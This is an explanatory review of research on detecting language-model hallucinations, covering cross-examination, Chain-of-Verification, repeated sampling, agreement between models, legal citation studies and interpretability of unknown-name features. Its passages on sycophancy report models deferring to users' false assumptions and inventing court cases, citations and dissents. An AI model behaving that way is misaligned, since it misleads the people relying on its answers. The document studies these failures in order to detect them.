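Examinations typically failed this way. In the researchers' sample, the examinee gave at least one wrong answer along the way in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of the cases where the examiner caught one. The 80% is based on few cases, because the sample included only 48 failed examinations, some of which were rejections of true claims.

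Cohen and colleagues suggest that the examinee may have learned many false facts that agree with one another. Another explanation is that it made them up while being questioned, to match the claim under examination. The remedies differ because a learned error will come back in a new conversation, while an improvised one may disappear.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, found many improvised errors. In one of their three question sets, each question was whether any US senator had ever represented a certain state and attended a certain university. The correct answer was always no. GPT-4 answered yes for New Hampshire and the University of Pennsylvania, naming John P. Hale. In a new session, it answered that Hale had gone to Bowdoin.

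Across the three sets, which also covered prime numbers and flight connections, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its false supporting claims as false in a new session, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The senator question is close to a test of existence, since it asks whether anyone fits a description. But Hale was a real person with a known education, so GPT-4 could check its claim against a known fact.

The errors also depended on how the models answered. The models nearly always began with yes or no and then justified that answer. When Zhang and colleagues told them to think step by step before answering, both models got every senator question right. Recent models that reason at length before answering may therefore make this mistake less often.

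Smaller models still tend to follow one unsupported claim with another. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this effect in long answers from open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, and the effect grew with model size. The later errors were also harder to detect. Semantic entropy, a resampling method, gave them scores about 30% lower than the first error in the run. An examiner that starts with a false claim and collects six more answers in the same conversation may make such a run more likely.

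### Two designs that hide part of the conversation

In *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), a model first answers a question, such as who wrote a given book and when it came out. Software then gives the answer, without the question, to the same model or to others and asks what the question was. Examples of answers followed by their questions show the model what to do.

The software repeats this five times, usually at rising temperatures, and compares each reconstruction with the original question. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. If *q* is the original question's vector and *q*₁ to *q*₅ are those of the reconstructions, the score is

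(1/5) × [cos(*q*, *q*₁) + … + cos(*q*, *q*₅)],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. A score below 0.91 counts as a hallucination.

The silt paper would probably fail this test. Given only "P. Tvedt and L. Okonmarsh, 2016", a model is unlikely to produce that title once, let alone five times. But the operations research book that GPT-4 invented in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment could pass. Given Hillier and Lieberman's names, a model would produce the title of their real book, which differs from the invented one by only a few words.

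Yehuda and colleagues tested the method on the casts of films, the authors and dates of books, and capital cities. When three models reconstructed the questions, AUCs for films and books ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, about 0.03 to 0.06 higher than those of SelfCheckGPT, which resamples answers to the original question. The researchers noticed that resampled answers often repeated the same mistake, and that reconstructing the question from the answer sometimes avoided it.

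The advantage was less clear when a model checked only itself. When the smallest Llama 2 model checked its own answers, the method tied with SelfCheckGPT for films and did slightly worse for books. Sometimes a model invented an answer and then reconstructed the exact question from it, which the researchers call hallucinating "back and forth". Using several models reduced this problem. The method also works less well for prolific authors, because many correct questions could lead to the same answer. It can also miss errors in answers that are mostly right, since a cast list with one extra actor still points to the right film.

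Chain-of-Verification does the reverse, keeping the question but hiding the draft answer. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used a single model, Llama 65B, to draft an answer, write questions to check it, answer those questions, and revise the draft. They varied what text the model was given while it answered the questions.

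One task was to list people in a given profession who were born in a given city. ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born. The table shows how Llama did on 56 questions of this type.

| What the model saw when answering its checking questions | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|
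| No checking | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| The draft and all the questions | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| All the questions, but no draft | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| One question at a time, and no draft | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

Checking the names without giving the model access to the draft removed 77% of the wrong ones but also 36% of the right ones. Precision, the share of listed names that were right, was still just over one third after checking.

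Asking checking questions produced most of the gain. Hiding the draft from the model helped a bit more, and it made a larger difference on a harder task that asked for members of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision on that task was 0.12 without checking, 0.15 when the model could see the draft, and 0.21 or 0.22 when it could not. Letting the model see its other checking questions made no consistent difference.

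The open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions only when the draft was not in the model's context. On the harder task, precision without the draft was 0.22 for open questions and 0.19 for yes-or-no questions. With the draft, it was 0.15 for both. The 0.03 difference is small, but it is consistent with the reasoning behind indirect queries.

Overall, the model answered about 70% of its individual checking questions correctly, although only 17% of the names on its original lists were right. The method is useful because of this gap, but it requires the model to have the relevant fact. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification can confirm a wrong answer. The people on Llama's lists generally had recorded birthplaces for the model to recall,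 whereas an invented author has no birthplace.

### When follow-ups should share a conversation

The examiner needs every answer in its context to find contradictions, but the examinee should usually have as little context as possible. *LM vs LM* gives both of them the claim and the earlier answers, which is convenient but lets the examinee stay consistent with what it has already said.

A contradiction is strong evidence even in a shared conversation, because the examinee produced it with its earlier answer in context. Agreement there is much weaker evidence, because the examinee may only have copied that answer.

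Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, show that a model may rarely correct itself within one answer. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept the wrong names that each model could contradict when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession, then let the model continue from its wrong answer. The models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of these names, depending on the model and the type of question. Nobody challenged the models' answers, and the study excluded reasoning models, which retract more often.

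A user can therefore run most of a cross-examination in new sessions. Each question has to make sense by itself, so "How did they count it?" becomes "How did Tvedt and Okonmarsh count silt in 'Seasonal Drift in Harbour Silt Counts'?" This extends the author-list method to more kinds of question. It also helps to ask each question more than once, because the user needs at least two answers about sampling dates, for example, to see whether they disagree.

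Some follow-up questions need the shared conversation. If a claim is ambiguous, the user can find out which paper the model meant only by asking in the conversation that produced the claim. The user might also want to show the model two conflicting answers and ask it to explain them. The user should get the separate answers first, because the model fits its explanation to what it sees. In the invented examination, the revised sampling dates were no more reliable than the original ones.

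None of the experiments covered here compared a full cross-examination in one conversation with the same examination in separate sessions. Chain-of-Verification comes closest, and it provides clearer support for hiding the original claim from the model being questioned than for hiding its other answers. For a nonexistent paper, hiding both seems safer, since an invented detail in one answer, such as a harbour, can influence later answers as easily as an invented title can.

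### Challenging an item the model has named

Unlike a question about existence, a question about details, such as "Which harbours did they study?", assumes that the paper exists, and a model may go along with that. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models and examined cases where a model had let a user's false assumption pass. Models could recognize the error when asked separately whether the assumption was true, so the paper attributes the lapse to deference rather than ignorance. The assumptions weren't specifically about whether something existed, but the problem applies here too. An examiner should include at least one question that lets the examinee say it doesn't know the paper.

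A model may also repeat an invented title but change other details of the reference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes earlier work in which ChatGPT, when prompted again, returned the same fabricated titles with different years and different PubMed identifiers (the numbers that a medical index assigns to papers). Someone who checked only whether the title came back would have become more confident that the paper existed, even though the changing years and identifiers suggested it didn't.

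Asking a model "Are you sure?" is even less informative. According to the recall figures above, ChatGPT reaffirmed 64% to 82% of its false claims when asked, so the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether his cases were real was using one of the weakest checks available.

The opposite error is to reject something real. No published test seems to have measured how often models do this when a user challenges a genuine paper or package, but results for factual claims suggest that it happens. When asked "Are you sure?", ChatGPT retracted 12% of its true PopQA claims, and cross-examination rejected 15%. In Yang and Jia's study, up to 23% of the answers that a model retracted without being questioned had been correct.

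Examiners are sometimes too strict and reject a claim even when the examinee hasn't given in. ChatGPT claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", and the researchers marked the claim as correct. Under questioning, ChatGPT listed Findon with two other writers, and the examiner rejected the claim because he was only one of the three. A real paper could be rejected in the same way if the original citation left out a co-author.

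Wrong answers can also lead the examiner to reject a true claim. In about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct claim, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer. This is a particular risk for little-known papers, since each extra question about the method, data or dates is another chance for the examinee to guess wrong.

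## Asking again in fresh sessions and asking other models

Asking the same question in several independent sessions, or asking several models, is simpler than cross-examination because the user only has to count how often the answers match. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers.

### How often two answers match

Suppose that a model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ whenever someone asks who wrote a certain paper. Two independent sessions both give that answer with probability *p*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ. They can match on any of the answers, but only on one at a time, so the total chance of a match is the sum of the squares:

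*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …

The 46% match rate for the three surnames in the first section comes from this formula, since 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. This table applies it to three made-up papers:

| Paper | How the model answers the author question | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|
| Real and well known | Right authors 90% of the time, ten other answers 1% each | 0.81 + 0.001 = 81% |
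| Invented, suggests nobody in particular | Twenty answers, 5% each | 20 × 0.0025 = 5% |
| Invented, sounds like a famous author's work | Famous author 70% of the time, thirty other answers 1% each | 0.49 + 0.003 = 49% |

The well-known paper is easy to tell from the invented paper that suggests no particular author. But answers about the invented paper that suggests a famous author match almost ten times as often as answers about the other invented paper, and more often than answers about many real papers. If a model lists an obscure paper's authors correctly half the time and gives each of fifty wrong lists 1% of the time, two answers match only 25.5% of the time. Any threshold low enough to accept that paper as real would also accept the invented paper that suggests a famous author.

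Extra sessions make the measured match rate more precise, but it still settles at 49% for the famous-sounding invention. Requiring three sessions to name the same expected author helps somewhat. Under that rule, the well-known paper passes 73% of the time (0.9³) and the famous-sounding invention 34% (0.7³). With ten sessions, the figures are 35% and 3%, so the rule rejects the invention almost every time but also rejects the well-known paper about two times in three.

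A low temperature makes inventions harder to detect. At temperature 0.5, the match rate for the famous-sounding invention would rise from 49% to about 99%, almost the same as for the well-known paper. This figure is rough because the software applies temperature to each token rather than to whole answers. The twenty equally likely answers would still match 5% of the time.

The formula also supports the earlier argument for indirect queries, because two answers to a yes-or-no question match at least half the time even if the model answers at random.

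### Comparing passages about people

Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT, a general detector based on repeated sampling. They had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 people, then generated 20 more passages about each person and compared every sentence of the original with all 20. In one version, they ask a model whether each new passage supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1 and a "yes" as 0, and the average is the sentence's score. A high score suggests that GPT-3 made the sentence up. For example, if 14 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence about someone's birthplace, the sentence scores 0.7.

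The researchers labelled only 27% of GPT-3's 1,908 sentences as accurate. They found some false information in 33%, and the other 40% had nothing to do with the real person. In many passages every sentence was unrelated to the person, so GPT-3 had invented the whole biography.

The paper reports that comparing samples detected false sentences better than methods that use the model's own token probabilities, though those methods also beat guessing. But the test provides little evidence about whether the method can detect invented entities, because everyone in it was real, and the researchers chose people from the longest fifth of the articles to avoid very obscure ones. The method also gives each sentence a single score, even if the sentence mixes true and false facts. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks individual facts instead.

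### Court cases that exist and court cases that don't

Official records show which court decided a case and who wrote the opinion, so researchers can test a model on thousands of cases without checking each answer by hand. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts. They put 14 kinds of question to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, using more than 800,000 queries. On questions with a recorded answer, error rates ranged from 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2). Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates are historical.

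The existence task was a direct query. The prompt gave a case's name, citation and year and asked whether it was a real case, "yes" or "no" only. All the cases in the main test were real, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore ran a second test with fake cases such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. This table shows the errors of both kinds:

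| Model | Real Supreme Court cases called fake | Fake Supreme Court cases called real | Real district court cases called fake | Fake district court cases called real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 17% | 7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4% | 66% | 0.1% | 97% |
| PaLM 2 | 5% | 17% | 2% | 71% |
| Llama 2 | 30% | 0% | 24% | 0% |

GPT-3.5 looked almost perfect on real cases because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. At the district court level, its "yes" answers were practically uninformative.

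Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had the opposite bias and preferred to deny that any case existed. That conclusion seems too strong for GPT-4, which accepted 80% of the real Supreme Court cases and none of the fake ones. A general preference for "no" can't explain that difference. The result doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 can reliably tell real cases from fake ones either, since a name like SolarFlare Technologies may simply sound invented. The researchers made up the fake cases themselves, and a model might be more likely to accept cases it had invented.

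Llama 2's answers depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added three worked examples, it called essentially all 15,000 real cases fake. The last example was a fake case with the answer "No", and Llama 2 may just have copied that answer.

### Steady answers that were wrong

The same study provides real examples of a model repeatedly giving the same wrong answer. The researchers drew ten answers at temperature 1 and calculated the share that matched the model's answer at temperature 0. A user might treat this share as the model's confidence, so the researchers compared it with how often the model was right.

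The models were overconfident on every task. When GPT-4 named the author of a Supreme Court opinion, its repeated answers matched its first one more often than it was right, by about 44 percentage points on average. It was right about 20% of the time, so roughly 64% of the repeated answers must have matched. Llama 2 was right about 1% of the time on appeals court opinions, and the same calculation gives about 59% agreement.

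Part of the reason is that the models had favourites. Llama 2 named Justice Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 did the same with Justice John McLean. The researchers asked this question only about real cases. But a model that names Story whenever it is unsure could name him just as steadily for a case that doesn't exist. (The next section covers what happens inside a model when it meets an unfamiliar name.)

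### Estimating errors from contradictions

Because agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, Dahl and colleagues used only disagreement as evidence. They had no answer key for five harder kinds of question, such as what a case's central holding was, so they asked each question twice at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers were consistent. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with two human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

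When two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the method misses a false answer that the model gives twice. The contradiction rate is therefore a lower bound on the error rate. For example, GPT-4 contradicted itself on only 8% of questions about what happened after a Supreme Court decision, because it tended to give the same answer, that the litigation had ended there, even though this is often wrong.

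A contradiction between two answers shows that at least one is false, so the safe lower bound on the share of false answers is half the contradiction rate. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the central holding in 60% of Supreme Court cases. The paper presents such figures as minimum hallucination rates, but 60% is the minimum share of cases where at least one of two answers was false, and the safe lower bound for a single GPT-4 answer on these holdings is 30%. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and never gives the same wrong answer twice would contradict itself in 51% of pairs (1 − 0.7²), although only 30% of its answers are false.

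Even that assumes the judge made no mistakes. A Supreme Court case can raise several legal questions, so two correct summaries might look inconsistent if each mentions a different question. With only 100 cases at each court level, the rates are also uncertain by several percentage points.

### Questions with false premises

Dahl and colleagues also asked about things that had never happened in real cases. One question was what a named justice or judge had argued in a dissent, when that person hadn't dissented. Another was in what year the Supreme Court had overruled a decision that it had never overruled. The table shows how often each model answered as if the premise were true:

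| Model | Nonexistent dissent, Supreme Court | Nonexistent dissent, courts of appeals | Nonexistent overruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 41% | 82% |
| PaLM 2 | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 2% | 3% |

GPT-4 rejected every fake Supreme Court case when asked directly, but described an imaginary dissent in 69% of the cases where it was asked for one. The two tests used different material, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the previous section's point that a model may go along with a false assumption in a question.

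Llama 2's near-perfect results are misleading. The model often rejected a question's premise by claiming that the case or the justice didn't exist. Both were real, but the researchers counted these answers as successes. The overruling question also told models to reply with only the year, which left them little room to object.

The study didn't repeat these questions, but doing so might have exposed the false premises, since a model that invents a dissent could easily invent a different one next time.

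### What later tests of legal citations found

Later work has instead mostly measured how often models invent cases when they draft legal text. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, significantly more than some earlier models.

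The 58% and 6.57% rates come from different tasks, so the drop between them doesn't show progress since 2024. Dahl and colleagues asked for details of randomly chosen cases, while a model drafting a brief chooses its own cases and can stick to famous ones. Dahl and colleagues found that errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases.

Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark for citation checking, partly from the 2024 study's data. GPT-5 caught all the nonexistent cases in it when it could search legal databases and the web, so this result doesn't show whether it could detect them from memory.

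### An audit of 69,557 citations

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, M.Z. Naser, an engineer at Clemson University, tested repeated prompting and agreement between models as checks on academic references. He asked ten models from six companies for papers on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. He ran each prompt three times, requesting at least eight papers and only ones the model was confident existed. The models were small or mid-sized and had no web search, so the results don't describe the strongest systems.

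Software looked up each of the 69,557 citations in the databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and scored the best match out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Scores of 80 or more counted as confirmed and scores from 65 to 79 as probable. In the headline figures, every citation scoring below 80 counts as hallucinated, which gives rates from 11.4% to 56.8% depending on the model.

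That threshold is too strict for measuring fabrication. Suppose a citation has the right authors and year but leaves out a subtitle that makes up half the title's words. It gets 30 points for the title and 40 for the rest, or 70 in all, and counts as hallucinated even though the paper exists.

Such citations seem to be common. Of those that Naser's headline figures count as hallucinated, 58.3% were probable matches. When GPT-4.1-mini searched the web for a sample of 75 probable matches, it judged 71 of them real. It also judged 8 of 75 citations with lower scores real. This check relied on another model, but it suggests that 65 is the better threshold for existence. Here is the difference for some of the models:

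| Model | Hallucinated if the threshold is 80 | Hallucinated if the threshold is 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Across all ten models, the rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick moves from fourth to second in the ranking. The 14% to 95% range that Xu and colleagues found isn't directly comparable with either set of rates, because they tested other models on other topics and used another matching method.

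Naser concludes that models distort real references more often than they invent new ones. The probable matches support this. Naser also calls another 31% of the "hallucinated" citations, which scored between 50 and 64, corrupted versions of real titles. But a citation can reach 50 points by sharing half its title words and its year with a real paper, even if all its authors are wrong. In a field with thousands of similar titles, an entirely invented citation could do that by chance.

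### Two filters for citations

The audit tested two ways to filter references without looking them up. One keeps a title if the same model produces it in at least two of three runs. The other keeps a title if several models produce it given the same prompt.

| Where the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One of three runs | 28.6% |
| Two or three of three runs | 88.9% |
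| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

The paper later gives match rates of 91.8% for titles cited by "at least" three models, 92.1% for at least four and 97% for at least five. The first rate contradicts the 95.6% rate for three or more models. The figures are consistent if 91.8% and 92.1% are the rates for exactly three and exactly four models. In that case, about 70% of the titles cited by three or more models must have been cited by five or more.

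Both filters clearly separate reliable titles from unreliable ones, but their exact accuracy is uncertain, partly because the strict threshold makes the match rates too low. For instance, several models might cite a real paper by the same shortened title and score below 80.

The other problem probably makes the filters look more effective than they are. In some of the audit's prompts, the model received a list of candidate papers and only had to pick the five most relevant. All ten models would tend to pick from the same list in every run, so those titles would pass both filters without any model having to remember them. The paper doesn't mention excluding these prompts from the filter results. The response counts suggest that these prompts made up about half of those that called for citations.

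The headline rates probably include them too. Naser reports that 55.0% of citations were hallucinated when he asked for foundational papers and 74.1% when he asked for recent ones. Both are well above the overall rate of 41.7%, so something else must have lowered the average.

### What the filters throw away

A filter's match rate describes only the titles it keeps. The repetition filter discards every title that appeared in only one run, but 28.6% of those titles in the audit were real, even at the strict threshold.

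How many real titles the filter discards depends on how many titles appear only once, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose a model's three runs produce 100 different titles, 40 that recur and 60 that don't. At Naser's rates, the filter keeps about 36 real titles and 4 false ones, and discards about 17 real ones, which is about a third of all the real titles.

Repeating a request for references is harsher on real papers than repeating the author question. A model that knows hundreds of papers on a topic may list eight of them in one run and eight others in the next. The table shows how the chance that a title appears in any one run affects its survival, counting only titles that appear at least once in three runs:

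| Chance that a run includes the title | Chance that the title passes the filter |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 70% | 81% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% |

If the test is whether a citation reappears in a new list, a real paper that the model includes in 30% of its lists will usually fail, and an invented title that it includes in 70% of them will usually pass. Someone checking a particular citation would do better to ask who wrote it.

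As with the author question, the papers that pass the filter are probably famous. Even before filtering, half of each model's confirmed citations were to papers that other researchers had cited at least several hundred times, compared with field medians of 50 to 100 citations.

### Whether other models are independent witnesses

A second model can expose an error that the first one repeats. If one model gives answer *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the other with probability *q*ᵢ, they match with probability *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + *p*₃*q*₃ + … Suppose each model gives its most common answer 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly among thirty others. The two models match 49% of the time if their most common answers are the same, which is as often as one model matches itself, but less than 2% of the time if those answers differ.

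Both situations occur. Comparing the two models' answers would often have exposed Llama 2's preference for Story and PaLM 2's for McLean. But any model that knows the operations research textbook by Hillier and Lieberman might attribute a similar-sounding invented title to them. Models learn from much of the same public text, so they can pick up the same associations. Five models have invented some of the same software package names, as a later section describes.

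Naser's audit measured how similar two models' reference lists were by dividing the number of shared titles by the number of distinct titles across both lists. Most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. At 0.2, two models that each list 100 titles share about 33. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 0.54, which would mean about 70 shared titles in lists of that length, and the two Llama 4 models scored 0.31.

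High overlap could mean that related models cite the same real papers or that they make the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had the two lowest hallucination rates at the strict threshold, so real papers probably account for much of their overlap. But the overlap also means that GPT-5-nano would confirm many of GPT-5-mini's titles without adding much new information. A model from another company is likely to be a better second check.

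The 87.4% for two models describes titles that only two of the ten models cited. A user who asks just two models can't separate those titles from the ones that all ten would have cited, so the accuracy of the matches should be higher than 87.4% on average, at least if the two models are no more alike than most pairs in the audit.

For general questions, asking other models seems to help less than one might expect. *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) tested this on 847 answers in which people had marked the errors. The software asks several models reworded versions of the question, and a judge model compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers.

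With new answers from several models, F1 for detecting flawed answers was 65.1, compared with 62.0 when all the new answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet. Using several models raised precision from 77% to 84% but recall only from 52% to 53%, so the other models mainly prevented false alarms. Almost half of the flawed answers went undetected either way. The number of new answers mattered little, as F1 stayed between 64.5 and 66.7 with anywhere from 3 to 20 of them.

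Citations may be different, because two models are less likely to invent the same title than to make the same mistake about a well-known fact. Naser's results suggest this, but they don't show how often each pair of models invents the same title. He has released the citations, so someone could remove the prompts that supplied a list and then count the shared titles that match no real work. If related models share many more of these titles than models from different companies do, agreement between related models should be treated as weaker evidence that a work exists.

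## What happens inside a model asked about a name it does not know

The experiments described so far examined only models' answers. They show that a model often gives different author lists for the same invented paper, but not why it lists authors at all when it could decline. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of failure by tracing the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

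### How to trace an answer

A language model computes many intermediate numbers between reading a prompt and producing a word. Each is hard to interpret because it contributes to many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates much of the original's computation using 30 million features. A feature is a component that becomes active on a particular kind of text, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers label each feature by reading passages that activate it.

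For each prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened others, and which made the next word more likely. Because the replacement model only approximates Claude, they then raised or lowered some features in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

### Declining by default

Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude continued with pickleball. This is a reasonable continuation, since a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. But when the researchers put the question to Claude as a chat user would, it apologized and answered that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. The tracing suggests how the chat version produced a refusal:

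1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is about.
2. The words of the name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. Meanwhile, features related to sports make the name of a sport more likely.
4. Nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, so they outweigh the sports features and Claude starts to apologize.

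The fourth step is different for Michael Jordan. Features linked to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude answers "Basketball". Claude declines unless it recognizes the name, so it doesn't need any evidence that Batkin is unknown.

The interventions mostly supported this explanation. When the researchers boosted the known-name features on the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, Claude sometimes gave replies like "Underspecified".

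However, boosting the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question didn't make Claude decline to answer, and Lindsey and colleagues generally had to push features well beyond their original strength to get interesting effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose the published examples from those successes.

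### A familiar researcher and the wrong paper

The same features help explain a false citation. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the tracing study, Claude declined to name one.

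| Question | Known-name features | "Can't answer" features | Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Active | Weak or inactive | Basketball |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Too weak to matter | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | A paper he didn't write |

Karpathy's name activated several of the features that Jordan's did, though less strongly. These features seem to have suppressed the refusal even though Claude couldn't correctly name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the features enough, Claude declined this question too. Without that intervention, Claude recognized Karpathy and answered as if it also knew one of his papers. Once it was going to answer, a famous deep-learning paper was a natural guess because Karpathy is well known in that field.

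Claude named a real paper, so its error was a wrong attribution rather than a fabrication. The same mechanism could also produce an invented title, but the study traces only this one false citation, in one model that is now two years old.

### Known and unknown names in other models

Earlier work on smaller models had found similar features. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied two sizes of Google's openly available Gemma 2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest. Then they looked for features that were active for one group but not the other.

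The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. In the smaller Gemma (2 billion parameters), the unknown-entity feature was active on Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, and on altered names such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then steered the model by adding a feature to its internal state while it processed the question. With the unknown-entity feature added, the smaller Gemma declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities and even one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. Both larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

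The added signal was about twice the size of the model's internal state, so this steering shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but not that it usually does. A better test was to alter the model so that it could no longer represent the unknown-entity feature. The model then refused much less often, which suggests that the feature matters in ordinary use.

The unknown-entity feature appears to work by interfering with recall. When the model is asked about a film, components called attention heads copy facts from the model's internal representation of the film's name. These heads attend less to unknown names, and adding the feature made them attend less to known names too.

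Signals like this may be widespread. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, examined 15 kinds of text-generation task. An estimator predicted hallucination from a model's internal state before the model responded, with an average accuracy of 84%.

### When a "no" is informative

So at least some models have an internal signal for unfamiliar names, but an unfamiliar name can belong to something real. Ferrando and colleagues took their unknown entities from a database of real things, and Josh Batson is a real researcher. If declining is the default, a model should give the same reply about an invented paper, an obscure paper and a paper published after its training ended.

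A "no" is therefore most informative when the model would recognize the thing if it existed. A supposedly landmark Supreme Court decision that the model doesn't recognize may well be invented, but a "no" about the harbour silt paper is very weak evidence that the paper is invented.

The value of a "no" also depends on how readily the model declines. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and entities by recombining pieces of real ones, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only names with no exact match in a text collection of over 2 trillion tokens, though a few could still exist elsewhere. They questioned six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and counted every response that didn't decline as a failure.

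Llama 3.1 8B failed 7.3% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 73.3% of the time. This gap may overstate how much more reliable Llama is, because the models that declined more often on invented names also tended to decline more often on real ones. Before trusting a model's "no", a user can test it by asking the same question about a few real items of similar obscurity. If the model declines those too, its "no" is almost no evidence that an item is invented.

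The six models also failed more often, on average, when asked what something meant (33.4% of questions) than when asked whether it existed (16.2%). The case for indirect queries still holds because it depends on comparing several answers, but someone who asks an open question only once may get an invented answer with nothing to compare it to.

Asking a model directly whether it knows a name can fail even when the model has an internal signal of whether it does. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Boosting the known-entity or unknown-entity feature moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly. In a small model, this signal may therefore have little effect on yes-or-no answers.

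### Why familiar names mislead

If recognizing a name suppresses refusal, invented papers should be hardest to detect when the question mentions a famous author or the title resembles a famous one. Neither tracing study tested this on invented papers, but it fits the case of GPT-4 and the operations research textbook, where a nearly familiar title led the model to name the same two authors three times.

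"20 Angry Men" is evidence for the opposite, since changing one number was enough to activate the unknown-entity feature. But that example comes from one small model, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. Researchers don't yet know how much a title can differ from a famous one before a model stops recognizing it, and the answer probably varies between models.

In the meantime, a user can leave the supposed author out of the question. Asking "Who wrote this paper?" instead of "What did Karpathy argue in this paper?" gives the model only the title to recognize.

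### Why models guess in the first place

The tracing shows how Claude suppresses guessing, but it doesn't explain why models are so inclined to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a statistical explanation. It reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. When ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked for the title of his dissertation, they gave three different titles, all wrong.

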